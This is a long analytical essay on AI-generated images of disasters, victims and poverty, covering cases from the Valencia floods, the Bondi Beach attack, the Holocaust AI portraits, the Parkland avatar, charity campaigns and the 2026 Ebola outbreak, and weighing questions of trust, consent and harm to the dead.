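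Arthur's method would be less conclusive today. He argued that AI systems could not generate a picture of an existing location, which was reasonable in 2024, but search grounding and reference pictures have since made it possible. A match with a street view now proves only that the street exists. A named photographer and an agency that vouches for the picture are better evidence. The scene in Sedaví has both, since Ramos (2024) photographed the piled-up cars there for Getty Images on 30 October (*Flooding And Heavy Rain In Valencia Region Of Spain*).

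Arthur suspected that the doubters did not want to believe in floods of that size because they would then have to worry about climate change. A few posts on X cannot confirm this, but a study of Sudan offers similar evidence. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) analysed the most-liked replies to posts about recordings from the country's civil war and politics. One recording was a synthetic conversation in which the head of the army seemed to plan an attack on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. Repliers more often objected to the man who had posted the recording, or defended the army.

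Mohamed also covers an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 replies, 91.4% distrusted his statement and 1.9% believed it. Evidently, blaming AI is not enough to clear a public figure, at least with an audience that already dislikes him. The most-liked replies are not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, however, and findings about a sound recording may not apply to images. Many repliers also rejected Ardol's claim because they thought the recording, with its overlapping voices and inside jokes, was too intricate for the AI of 2023, an argument that weakens as generators improve.

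### Trust in genuine news pictures

If convincing fakes are everywhere, people may stop believing real photographs, including those of disasters whose victims need their help. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, run with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two picture quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to say which was AI-generated. The other group saw real photographs and had to say where they were taken.

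Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options (left, right, both and neither). *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, describes a similar result from a large cross-country study, in which people often did no better than chance at telling AI-generated media from human-made media.

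Readers who took the AI quiz, and had just learned that they could not tell real pictures from fake ones, were more concerned about misinformation than the other group by 0.31 standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. Their trust in news outlets and social media was only about 0.05 standard deviations lower. Trust in their own newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, barely changed, dropping about 0.02 points on a scale where the average was 2.9 out of 3.

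Over the next three days, they also made 2.5% more visits to the newspaper's website than the other group, and over five months about a third fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues' explanation is that when every source becomes less reliable, one that readers think can still check what is real becomes relatively more valuable, so they turn to it. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern between the groups.

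This is good evidence against a sudden collapse of trust among people like these. About 94% of them subscribed to a quality newspaper, and people who get their news from TikTok may well react differently. Taking one quiz is also very different from seeing fakes for years. More seriously, the experiment measured trust in outlets, not whether readers believed a particular photograph of a real flood. It also tested a warning about fakes and did not try to deceive anyone. A more direct test would show some people synthetic disaster pictures as news, then measure whether they believed genuine ones.

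Some distrust of news images is justified. After an earthquake killed more than 800 people in eastern Afghanistan on 31 August 2025, the Times, the Daily Express, MailOnline, the Mirror and the Sun all published pictures of it that were probably AI-generated. The outlets removed the pictures when fact-checkers contacted them, according to Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets*. The usual advice to rely on established news organisations in an emergency is still good, but a reader who remembers those pictures could fairly ask how the next ones were checked.

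### How much of this is new?

Despite these cases, generators may not have made much difference. After the Kamchatka earthquake, the German broadcaster DW judged that much of the false content was old footage, as in earlier breaking news. The most-viewed false clip identified in *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* (Elmas, 2025), with more than 15 million views, was a real 2017 video of high waves in Durban, South Africa. Other false clips were real footage of a storm in Turkey and a landslide in Greenland. Alt News found that an X post claiming the tsunami had killed thousands used a four-year-old clip and got 1.6 million views.

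During the Valencia floods, too, people spread misinformation without using AI. Briceño (2024), in *No, this video doesn't show floods in Valencia, Spain*, traced one supposed video of the disaster to floods in central Europe the month before. Euronews (2025) checked photographs that an X user had posted as proof that journalists were hiding the dead. One came from an eight-year-old article about a street-racing court case in Los Angeles. There is also little sign that AI in itself makes a lie more persuasive. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), an experiment with written articles, people generally trusted fake news written by AI as much as fake news written by humans.

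Old footage can do most of the same harm, as the sceptic says, but whoever made the Gaza image would have needed a camera crew and child actors without a generator. Generators have also given people a new way to dismiss real photographs. Deniers used to say that a photograph was staged, and others could then ask who had staged it and how. Now they can say it's AI without having to explain any of that.

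Another objection is that many viewers treat these pictures as symbols, as Amy Kremer said of the one showing the girl with the puppy. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument. After a knife attack on a train in eastern England in November 2025, synthetic images of the scene circulated that roughly matched what witnesses described. The researchers classed them as only "narrowly inaccurate", because people who believed them would act much as they would after seeing real photographs. That is reasonable for someone forming a general impression of the attack, but the same images could mislead a paramedic trying to work out how many people were hurt.

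Using a synthetic image as a symbol can also backfire. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels, suggests that people's dislike of AI may lead them to disbelieve claims that appear beside labelled images. If so, a campaigner who illustrates a real flood with a labelled AI image of a victim may make some viewers think there was no flood. The researchers only suspect this effect, and it needs testing on real posts.

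The best-supported objection is that few fakes have any consequences. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed 112 of Full Fact's checks of content that was or might have been AI-made, including 15 about accidents, disasters and emergencies. They judged that 66 of the 112 had little or no potential to cause a specific harm. In 24 of these cases too few people believed the claim, and in 19 the subject did not matter, as with a picture of a supercar that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires. Even among the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no such potential.

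These are judgements about what could happen, made with a model that does not count fear or a false belief as harm. They don't prove that the 46 items with potential for harm caused any, or that the others were harmless. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of AI and political disinformation, cites research showing that people meet misinformation less often than commonly assumed but worry about it a good deal. Some of the distrust that people attribute to fakes may come from hearing about them rather than seeing them.

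One of the 66 items was a video of Hurricane Melissa. Many commenters believed it, but most lived nowhere near the storm, so believing it could not have led them to do anything dangerous. False footage is more dangerous when it reaches people who may be in a disaster's path. The Kamchatka clips reached countries under a tsunami alert, where some viewers had to decide within hours whether to leave home. Most of the 39 million views of the Japanese clip were probably as harmless as those of the Melissa video. A false picture of Church Street could do more damage with 300 views if nearly all of them came from people in Tewkesbury on the night the river rose.

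## What is owed to victims and their families?

A synthetic picture of someone who has died can distress their family even if the caption is honest. If the woman on the car in Tewkesbury has the face of a resident who drowned, the resident's son may open the council's planning page and see his mother alive, waiting for a rescue boat.

Pictures of identifiable victims can involve at least four separate wrongs:

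- using someone's likeness without consent;
- inventing a false record of how they suffered or died;
- making relatives go through their grief again;
- turning the victim into an object of suspicion or mockery.

A false record and a relative's grief need different remedies. An honest label largely solves the problem of a false record but does nothing for the son in Tewkesbury. Getting his permission would address his grief, though the scene would still be invented.

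### A wounded man cast as an actor

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer who had recently moved to Australia. He posted a bloody selfie and gave a television interview on the beach in a bandage. A fake image that spread afterwards shows him smiling while a woman applies fake blood to his face, as though he were an actor. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025) reports that the image got more than 41,000 likes on X and contained Google's SynthID watermark. The clothes resembled those in the real footage, so whoever made the fake had probably given the generator a frame from it.

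Ostrovsky told reporters he saw the fakes as hospital staff wheeled him into surgery to remove bullet fragments, according to 1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025). In another picture, someone had edited out his bandages to suggest he had no wound.

The fake blood wronged Ostrovsky more than the use of his selfie without consent, because it turned evidence of his injury into evidence against him. A portrait made by an admirer from the same selfie might only have mildly annoyed him. The usual ways of checking the image made things worse. Grok told X users that the fake was consistent with a real photo, and Gizmodo found that ChatGPT and Claude also called it real. A later article promoting a conspiracy theory about the attack cited Grok as evidence that a picture of Ostrovsky covered in blood was fake, according to AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*.

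Mockery can wrong a victim without deceiving anybody. On 7 January 2026, an officer of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, killed Renée Good in Minneapolis. Within a week, *'Digital desecrations'* (Mantzarlis, 2026) had counted more than 20 AI videos impersonating her, including one in which she jokes about her own death. Few viewers would think that a dead woman had recorded it, so few need an AI label to know it is fake. Yet when Mantzarlis reported three mocking videos to YouTube, the platform labelled one and left all three up.

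People mocked the dead long before AI. White Americans once mailed each other photographs of lynchings, and in the 1990s a website called Rotten.com collected pictures of corpses. Julie Carpenter, a technology ethics researcher, told Mantzarlis that the new element is a kind of ventriloquism, in which the victim seems to join in the mockery with their own face and voice.

### Murdered children as narrators

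In 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered two-year-old James Bulger in north-west England. Thirty years later, TikTok users posted clips in which an animated toddler introduces himself as James and describes the crime. Some shots were set beside railway tracks like those where James's body was found. LBC's *James Bulger's mother condemns 'disgusting' AI clips on TikTok of murdered son* (2023) reports that his mother, Denise Fergus, called the clips disgusting and that TikTok removed them. According to Dexerto's *TikTok slammed as AI videos of murder victim go viral*, she said the clips had made her relive the horror.

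Daily Friend reports that she objected to anyone using "the face and a moving mouth" of a dead child, but did not mind people talking about the case. A newspaper could retell every fact of the murder without doing what she complained of.

The husband of James Bulger's mother asked one producer, based in the Philippines, to take down a clip, and the producer replied that they were trying to raise awareness of terrible cases, according to Newsio (2023). OODA Loop's *AI is being used to give dead, missing kids a voice* (2023) notes that other creators said the same. This is a poor defence in the Bulger case, which had been notorious in Britain for three decades. It would be a better defence for a clip about a little-known murder, but only if the clip got the facts right. All That's Interesting describes a video about Royalty Marie Floyd, whose grandmother killed her in 2018 when she was 20 months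 old. The child in the video is a month older and is named Rody, so a viewer who wanted to learn more could not have searched for the real girl by name.

The same series of clips included Madeleine McCann, who disappeared in Portugal in 2007. Parents of a missing child could see a clip in this style that presents their child as dead, although nobody has confirmed the death.

The evidence about grief consists of a few relatives' statements to the press, and relatives who didn't mind had little reason to make one. This evidence can't show how many families feel as Fergus does, but that doesn't weaken her own complaint.

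### Invented lives for real victims

In spring 2025, Facebook pages began posting portraits of children killed in the Holocaust, with short biographies. Provereno's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) examined nearly a dozen such pages. Many of the names belonged to real victims listed in the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, but the faces were AI-generated and most of the biographical details were invented. The pages showed several different faces for Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in Kraków in 1928. The only two women of that name in the database were born in 1889 and 1909, neither of them in Kraków.

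The Facebook page 90's History copied real names and dates from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts and paired them with portraits invented using AI. The Memorial called this a "profound act of disrespect", according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025).

The motive seems to have been money. A BBC investigation traced many of the Holocaust images to creators in Pakistan whom Facebook pays for popular posts. One man who worked in the same Facebook groups, though not on these images, did not know what the word "Holocaust" meant when the BBC first asked him. Provereno estimated that a post with 9,600 likes could have earned its owner about $77.

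AI-generated portraits of invented Auschwitz victims make it easier to doubt the very few genuine photographs from inside the camp, although the portraits are sympathetic and arguably help people remember. Pawel Sawicki, the Memorial's spokesman, told the BBC that people had begun commenting on its own posts that the photographs were AI-generated, which is direct evidence of misplaced doubt. He also raised a reasonable fear, so far only a fear, that Holocaust deniers could point to the fake victims and say that the rest were fabricated too.

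Some of the people in these posts are still alive. Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, showed one post to Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland. "The photograph is not of me," he said. The post gave the wrong year and country of birth and placed him in Auschwitz, which he never reached because bombing had destroyed a bridge and his train was diverted. Kraus had already published a memoir of what really happened. Without insulting him, the post replaced his account of his childhood with one that would get more clicks.

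Other posts describe victims who never existed and so have no relatives to object on their behalf. Digital Journal reports, for example, that there is no record of Hannelore Kaufmann, whom posts describe as a girl from Berlin.

### What parents can agree to

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when he died in the February 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida. In August 2025, former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta published a five-minute interview with an AI avatar of Joaquin. Many viewers found it ghoulish, but Joaquin's parents, Manuel and Patricia, had wanted an avatar, and Manuel had approached Acosta about the interview, according to The Washington Post's *Jim Acosta sparks fury with 'interview' of dead Parkland teen's AI avatar* (2025). Manuel told those who objected to the use of AI that "the real problem is that my son was shot."

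His parents had used AI on his behalf before. Spencer (2024), in *The voices of kids murdered in the Parkland mass shooting*, describes a campaign in which they and five other families sent members of Congress recorded phone messages in the synthetic voices of relatives who had died by gunfire. Joaquin's message explained that his parents had used AI to recreate his voice. But in the interview, a chatbot generated the answers on the spot. It told Acosta that it believed in "a mix of stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement", Semafor reports. The parents want a ban on the sale of guns like the one that killed their son, and the avatar's answer, which reads like a chatbot's compromise, was blander than anything they would have written.

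Hany Farid, the digital forensics specialist, objected that such an interview could not reasonably represent what the boy would want to say. Oliver had answered similar criticism in 2024 by telling Spencer, "I know exactly what my son thought," and pointing to everything Joaquin had written online. He may well have known, but Joaquin would have been in his mid-twenties by the time of the interview, and people change their minds between 17 and 25.

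The parents' consent does settle that they can share their own photographs and recordings, and that nobody is forcing the result on them. Boing Boing (2025) saw nothing inherently wrong with an avatar that helped them grieve, but thought the public interview went too far. Whether the use is private or public matters, but who chose the words matters more. When parents write a script and say so, listeners can treat it as the parents' argument in their son's voice. In this interview, the chatbot said that Joaquin believed in community engagement without anyone having decided that he did, yet Acosta said he felt as if he had really been speaking with Joaquin. The audience could be confused in the same way, and a family cannot consent to that for them.

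A family also cannot consent for other people whose interests are at stake. In May 2025, an Arizona family showed a court an AI video in which the likeness of a relative killed in a road-rage incident addressed the man who had killed him. The judge said he loved the video and imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter, about ten years. He might have imposed the same sentence without it. But the defendant stood to lose a great deal if invented words influenced the judge, and the family's permission did not protect him from that.

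### When relatives disagree

None of these cases involved a dispute within a family, but such disputes are easy to foresee. Families may also disagree with each other. According to Spencer, Parkland families have campaigned on both sides of the gun debate, so a synthetic classroom scene commissioned by one family might show another family's child in support of a cause that the child's parents oppose. The Olivers' consent covers only Joaquin, so it fairly clearly would not permit depicting another child.

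The question is harder when a victim's parents disagree about whether their child should be depicted. OpenAI's rule for Sora let "authorised representatives or estate owners" ask the company to stop depicting someone who had died, but the person with that formal authority may not be the one who was closest to the victim.

There is a good argument for letting one close relative's objection prevail when the proposed picture shows the victim dying or speaking. A relative who wants the picture can still publish real photographs and argue in their own name, but one who objects cannot avoid the picture once it spreads. The same veto over books or articles would be far too strong, because one brother could suppress another's account of their sister's death. Fergus's distinction between discussing a murder and animating the murdered child is a sensible limit for the veto.

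Relatives also give evidence about what the dead person would have wanted. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, said that AI videos of him were "NOT what he'd want", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Manuel Oliver was equally sure he knew what his son would have wanted. Either could be wrong, but wrongly refusing a video does not attribute invented words to the dead person.

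### Historical figures and free expression

In the three weeks after Sora's launch in 2025, users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police, according to The Public's Radio. In mid-October, after complaints from his estate and his daughter, Bernice King, OpenAI paused all depictions of him. The BBC's *OpenAI stops 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* reports that the company continued to allow videos of other famous people, including John F. Kennedy and Queen Elizabeth II.

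OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, then said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. These positions are hard to reconcile. Families rarely object to flattering portraits, so a family veto would mostly block critical ones, where free expression matters most. Novelists, cartoonists and film-makers have always portrayed the famous dead without asking their heirs, and a generator lets a student who cannot afford actors do the same.

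Bernice King replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. That test is too strict, because much satire is foolish. A better objection is that the videos look real. Audiences know that an actor playing King in a film isn't him, but a video with King's own face and voice can pass for archive footage once someone copies it without its context. Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethicist, told the BBC that such videos come too close to rewriting history. A cartoonist could make the same joke about the grocery store without that risk, so the free-expression argument is much stronger for portraying King than for faking footage of him.

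The case for depicting victims is weaker when they were private people. James Bulger had no public conduct to criticise or satirise. The public has an interest in how he died and how the courts treated his killers, but people can discuss both without recreating his face.

An opt-out system also puts the work on relatives. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, told her followers that she got daily emails about AI videos of him and found fighting them "overwhelming, and depressing", Axios reports. Relatives have to know that a video exists before they can complain about it, which often means watching it. Henry Ajder, a specialist in generative AI, told the BBC that many of the dead have no well-resourced estate to complain for them. Most people who die in floods and shootings have no such estate.

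### Can anyone wrong the dead?

In most of these cases, a living person has a complaint. Ostrovsky and Kraus can speak for themselves, and Bernice King and Fergus were themselves upset. Whether the dead can be wronged matters most when no relatives survive, as with many Holocaust victims, or when the relatives have agreed, as the Olivers did.

Victims who have died arguably can't be harmed, because harming someone means making them worse off, and a dead person is no longer there to be worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Ernest Partridge as writing that after death "no events can alter a moment of a person's life".

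George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued in 1984 that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person who was once alive. Hauskeller (2017) explains that Pitcher defined harm as a violation of someone's important desires and interests, which people can suffer without knowing. Suppose a woman cares all her life about her good name, and someone slanders her after her funeral. On Pitcher's view, the slander doesn't have to change the past to harm her. It makes it true that her desire was always going to be thwarted, so she was worse off while she still had it. In the same way, a father's efforts to raise devout children turn out to have been futile if the children give up the faith after he dies.

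Critics reply that harm has to change someone's body or mind. *The vulnerability of the dead*, a philosophy paper that defends Pitcher and Feinberg, answers that this assumes well-being depends only on experience. In one of its examples, Priam, king of Troy, dies contented while the Greek fleet is still at sea. He never learns that his city will burn, yet it seems odd to say that all went well for him. The paper also gives an example that counts against its view, in which a painter dies miserable and becomes famous afterwards. It is hard to believe that the fame made his life any better.

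The theory fits some of these cases better than others. It fits King, who spent his life on a public cause and presumably cared how people would remember him. It fits James Bulger badly, because a two-year-old has no wishes about his reputation, although the clips of him are among the most disturbing. Partridge's own view, that people can wrong the dead without harming them, may suit James's case better. Others, such as James Stacey Taylor, deny that the dead can be wronged or harmed, but anyone who agrees with Taylor can still condemn the clips for what they did to James's mother. The disagreement matters more for the Oliver interview, because Joaquin may have a complaint against parents who were trying to honour him if the dead can be wronged. Otherwise, the main remaining objection is that the interview misled viewers.

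### Does the claim fade with time?

OpenAI's rule in early October 2025 let estates object on behalf of "recently deceased" public figures, but the company did not tell Axios how it defined the phrase. Within two weeks it had made an exception for Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968.

Pitcher and Feinberg's theory suggests that a dead person's claim usually weakens over time, because most people care less about the distant future. *The vulnerability of the dead* suggests that the fall of Troy would have been less bad for Priam if it had happened a century after his death. A poet who hoped for immortal fame might be an exception.

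The relatives' claim depends more on who is still alive than on how many years have passed. Fergus was still in distress 30 years after her son's murder, and a cut-off of ten or twenty years would have excluded her. Once everyone who knew a victim has died, a picture can no longer renew anyone's grief.

The objection to a false record can grow stronger over the same period. Kraus could see that the boy in the Facebook post wasn't wearing glasses and say it was somebody else. In a few decades no Holocaust survivor will be alive to do that, and historians will have only the documents and photographs to rely on.

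## Do invented pictures of epidemics and poverty wrong the people they resemble?

If a generator invents the woman on the car in Tewkesbury from text alone, she has no son to upset and nobody needs to give consent. Invented people are useful to aid organisations, which need pictures of hunger, violence and disease to raise money and attention. The people in real photographs of these things are often in a poor position to refuse. Using an invented child on a fundraising poster also avoids the risk that classmates will recognise a real one.

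People can object to an invented picture even if no one recognises themselves in it, because it can give a false account of a real famine or epidemic, or present a whole population as helpless.

### Amnesty International's Colombian protesters

Colombian police brutally suppressed national protests in 2021. For the second anniversary, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted three AI-generated images on Twitter, according to *Amnesty International uses AI generated images of Colombian human rights abuses* (CathNews, 2023). *Amnesty International criticised for using AI-generated images* (Taylor, 2023) describes one that shows police officers dragging a woman away. That scene was invented, although the police violence was well documented.

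Amnesty said it wanted to protect people. Many of the protesters had covered their faces to avoid being identified. *1st May 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes a spokesperson who explained that the images gave the protests coverage "without endangering anyone who was present". This is a serious reason, because a photograph that helps Amnesty's campaign could also help the police find a witness.

Most of the critics were politically sympathetic to Amnesty. Roland Meyer, a media scholar, supported the cause but called the method "profoundly wrong" because photorealistic images blur the line between fact and fiction. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights video network WITNESS, said in PetaPixel's *'It Devalues Photographers'* (2023) that such images put pressure on journalists and human rights defenders to "prove real". He added that a government could warn of fakes in advance and then dismiss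 compromising footage when it appeared. This version of the liar's dividend is a particular worry for Amnesty because its influence depends on its evidence, and the Colombian police could truthfully have said that the woman in the picture did not exist.

Amnesty removed the images, and *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images* (Pontone, 2023) reports that it apologised. Amnesty's argument about safety was a good reason to hide the protesters' faces, but it doesn't explain why the pictures had to look like photographs, since a drawing would have hidden the faces equally well.

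### Charities, UN bodies and stock sites

Besides Amnesty, the children's charity Plan International, the food charity Charity Right and the World Health Organization (WHO) have used AI-generated images in marketing or communication, according to *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024). The United Nations later withdrew a video that mixed real footage with AI re-enactments of sexual violence, according to Particle.news' *AI 'Poverty Porn' Spreads From Stock Sites to Aid Campaigns*.

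Cost is a large part of the appeal. A photographer for a global health campaign can cost thousands of dollars, and arranging travel, permits and participants takes several days. A generator avoids all of that, along with copyright negotiations. Cuts in US funding have made the savings more attractive, according to e-mc2.gr's *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*.

A charity that generates a picture also doesn't need anyone's informed consent. It may want to spare a frightened person from being photographed, or it may just want to avoid the trouble of asking. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, suspects the second motive is common. He told reporters that organisations were turning to synthetic images "because it's cheap and you don't need to bother with consent and everything".

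Alenichev's most direct evidence comes from 2025. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) called the practice "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a two-page commentary in The Lancet Global Health. "Poverty porn" is the aid sector's term for pictures that exploit suffering to raise money. Alongside the commentary, Alenichev shared a collection of more than 100 AI-generated images from global health and charity campaigns. According to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*, he told a reporter that the images copied the "visual grammar of poverty", with its empty plates and cracked earth.

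The collection shows that several organisations ended up with very similar images, but it doesn't show what share of charity images is synthetic. Alenichev and others believe the use of synthetic images is growing. *Poverty porn and AI*, from Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, stresses that many organisations have never considered it and says that colleagues were appalled.

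Charities, like anyone else, can license AI-generated images of extreme poverty from stock sites instead of making their own. A search for "poverty" on Adobe Stock and Freepik brings up dozens of them. Executives of such sites describe their companies as marketplaces that follow the law, a position that leaves the choice of picture to the seller and the buyer.

In *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, the International Broadcasting Trust, a British media charity, urges charities to refuse all AI-generated stock images in order to end the market for them. It makes an exception for some projects closely supervised by photographers, campaigners and AI specialists. A boycott would at least stop charities from paying for stereotypes, but it probably wouldn't end the market. Others buy these images too, and a charity that stops buying them can generate the same picture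 itself for a few cents.

### Why the pictures look alike

Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens reported an earlier test in The Lancet Global Health in 2023. They tried to reverse the usual charity picture by asking Midjourney for Black African doctors treating suffering white children, but the generator kept making the children Black.

For *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev and colleagues gave Midjourney 5.1 a simpler prompt, "doctors help children in Africa". In one image, an elephant watches over the children in place of the doctor. Another is a conventional "white saviour" picture, in which an outsider rescues passive Africans. The researchers trace both to the pictures that generators presumably learned from, including safari advertising, Disney films and a century of charity appeals. To see how common these clichés are, they searched the web and in less than a minute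 found a volunteering site that offered villages and elephants as the "real Ghana experience".

Two published results from one prompt can't show how often Midjourney does this. The tests are also old. Image generators now follow instructions much more closely, so a request for Black doctors and white patients would probably succeed today. But they are still likely to produce clichés when a prompt leaves out details, as when a designer in a hurry types "poverty in Africa" without specifying a city, a school uniform or a nurse from the local hospital.

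Model makers could correct this by changing the training data. Alenichev and colleagues consider that a short-term comfort that leaves the real pictures and their history untouched, and they would rather see money go to local photojournalists. They are a little hard on the technical fix, since a generator that stopped adding elephants would be an improvement. But no correction to the data would let a generator show what a particular clinic in Ituri looks like, which a photographer who lives there already knows.

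### What the aid sector's codes require

Aid organisations had rules about pictures of suffering long before image generators existed. CONCORD, the confederation of European development charities, adopted a code of conduct on images and messages in 2006, and Dóchas, the Irish network, has promoted it among its members. Charities that sign it agree to represent situations truthfully, to avoid stereotypes and sensationalism, and to use pictures with the understanding, participation and permission of the people shown. *Putting the People in the Pictures First*, a set of guidelines from the British network Bond, is largely about obtaining consent properly.

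Nobody drafted these rules for invented people, but the duties to be truthful and to avoid stereotypes still apply in full. These are the duties a generated picture of a starving child is most likely to break. A charity that thinks of the rules mainly as consent rules could wrongly conclude that a generator solves its problem, because there is nobody to ask for permission.

The codes also call for participation. When a photographer asks a mother for permission, she can say that she would rather stand outside her shop than sit on the ground. Nobody from the place has that opportunity when a generator makes the picture. A charity could restore some of it by showing a draft to people who live there and changing what they object to. Although a dozen residents can't consent on behalf of a district, they would notice mistakes such as an out-of-place elephant.

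### Can a picture wrong a whole group?

The most straightforward complaint is that stereotyped pictures harm individual members of the group they depict. A Congolese engineer looking for work in Brussels may meet an employer whose idea of Congo comes from charity posters. *Equitable imagery in global health*, a qualitative study, argues that images influence funding priorities and policy, and that showing people in poorer countries as passive recipients of aid reinforces unequal power. Such pictures may plausibly do harm collectively over decades, but it is much harder to show that any one of them does. Nobody could trace the employer's hiring decision to a particular poster, whether a photographer or a generator made it.

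A picture may also insult people without changing how anyone treats them. Part of respecting someone is seeing a particular person, with a name, a trade and opinions. A photographer who meets a hungry girl can learn her name and what she thinks of the food aid, but a generated girl has no name or opinions to learn. She is in the picture only because she looks the way donors expect a poor child to look, so the picture presents everyone who looks like her as an interchangeable example of need. It is reasonable to say that this fails to respect the group.

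Novelists invent poor people all the time, which suggests that invention is not itself the wrong. But a novelist usually gives an invented family a history and some thoughts of their own, and readers know that it is a novel. A realistic stock picture of a crying child gives the child no history or thoughts, and viewers don't know that the child is invented.

Labeling an invented picture as AI-generated doesn't stop it from insulting the people it resembles. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) opens with a picture of a woman and a child on cracked earth, captioned as AI-generated. No reader is deceived, and the picture serves as an example of the problem. On a fundraising page, the same picture with the same label would still repeat the cliché.

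Sadki, who writes as a member of the aid sector, thinks that blaming AI excuses organisations too easily, and that the sector's colonial mindset is the real problem. This is largely right about stereotypes. Charities published degrading photographs for decades before they had image generators, and a person still has to approve each generated image.

But a charity can defend a stereotyped photograph, unlike a generated picture, by saying that the child was there and was hungry. If accused of exaggerating a famine, it can identify the photographer, the date and the village. With a generated picture, it can only say that there are real children like the one shown. That may be true, but the charity should then show evidence about those children, because the picture is not evidence.

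A synthetic image can also spare a real child from living for years with a photograph of her worst day, which her parents may have agreed to while they were waiting for food. It may well be a lesser wrong than a humiliating photograph. But it is worse than a drawing, or a local photographer's picture of people who wanted to appear in it, and charities can use either.

### Epidemics are harder to see than storms

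Storm pictures show the danger itself, so anyone in downtown San Francisco could disprove the November flood video by looking out of a window. A resident of Bunia, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, can't check that way whether Ebola has reached the next street. *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak in the DRC* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026) points out that viruses, transmission routes and laboratory findings are invisible to most people, who have to rely on experts, authorities or the media.

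A picture of an epidemic therefore has to show something else, such as protective suits, coffins, maps or officials. These are easy to generate and hard for a viewer to check. During the 2026 hantavirus outbreak on a Dutch cruise ship, a TikTok video used an AI-generated world map with dozens of clusters of infection. The real number of cases was still in single digits, according to Alethea, a company that monitors online disinformation. The map showed no sick people or frightening scenes, but it misled viewers about how close the disease was, which was what they most needed to know.

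Invented pictures can also show officials. JamiiCheck's *FALSE Dr. Ruth Aceng announces school lockdown* (2026) examined a TikTok video in which Aceng, presented as Uganda's health minister, appeared to close all schools because of Ebola. A detector rated the speech as AI-generated, and Aceng no longer held the post. Another official had told the public that schools would stay open and should report any pupil with symptoms. A parent who believed the video might have kept a child at home, where no teacher would notice a fever.

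As people in Kenya argued over an American plan for an Ebola quarantine centre, a picture spread of dancers supposedly welcoming patients at Nairobi's airport. *Did Kenyan Dancers welcome Ebola Patients at JKIA?* (Ajema, 2026) traced it to a 2015 stock photograph of dancers waiting for Barack Obama, still covered in the agency's watermarks. TikTok users posted AI-generated content with similar claims. Both the photograph and the AI-generated content were used to claim that foreigners had already brought the disease in, although a court had suspended the plan and no patients had arrived.

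### Ebola in 2026

The WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda an international emergency on 17 May 2026. The virus was Bundibugyo, a rare species with no approved vaccine or treatment. By early December, Congo had more than 12,000 confirmed cases, according to *Ebola : l'ONU met en garde contre les conséquences des conflits*.

False beliefs about this Ebola outbreak have led to violence. Silva and Mwai (2026), in *As mentiras que alimentam ataques contra profissionais de saúde*, report that a crowd in Bunia attacked Red Cross volunteers during a burial because of a rumour, spread locally and online, that the coffin was empty. Daniel Uyirwoth Welo, a 27-year-old volunteer, said people beat him with shovels and machetes. Silva and Mwai identified 12 cases of resistance to Ebola control measures and verified seven from social media footage. On 1 July, people burned down a treatment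 centre in Bafwabango.

The charity ActionAid estimates that nearly one in three people in Ituri, the province at the centre of the outbreak, do not believe Ebola is real, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. Patients arrive late for treatment, and families withhold the names of people who may be infected. In Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC urge coordinated action against misinformation undermining Ebola response* (2026), the WHO's representative in Kenya, Neema Rusibamayila Kimambo, said that information affects whether those people come forward. That same day, Kenya confirmed its second case, a relative of the first patient.

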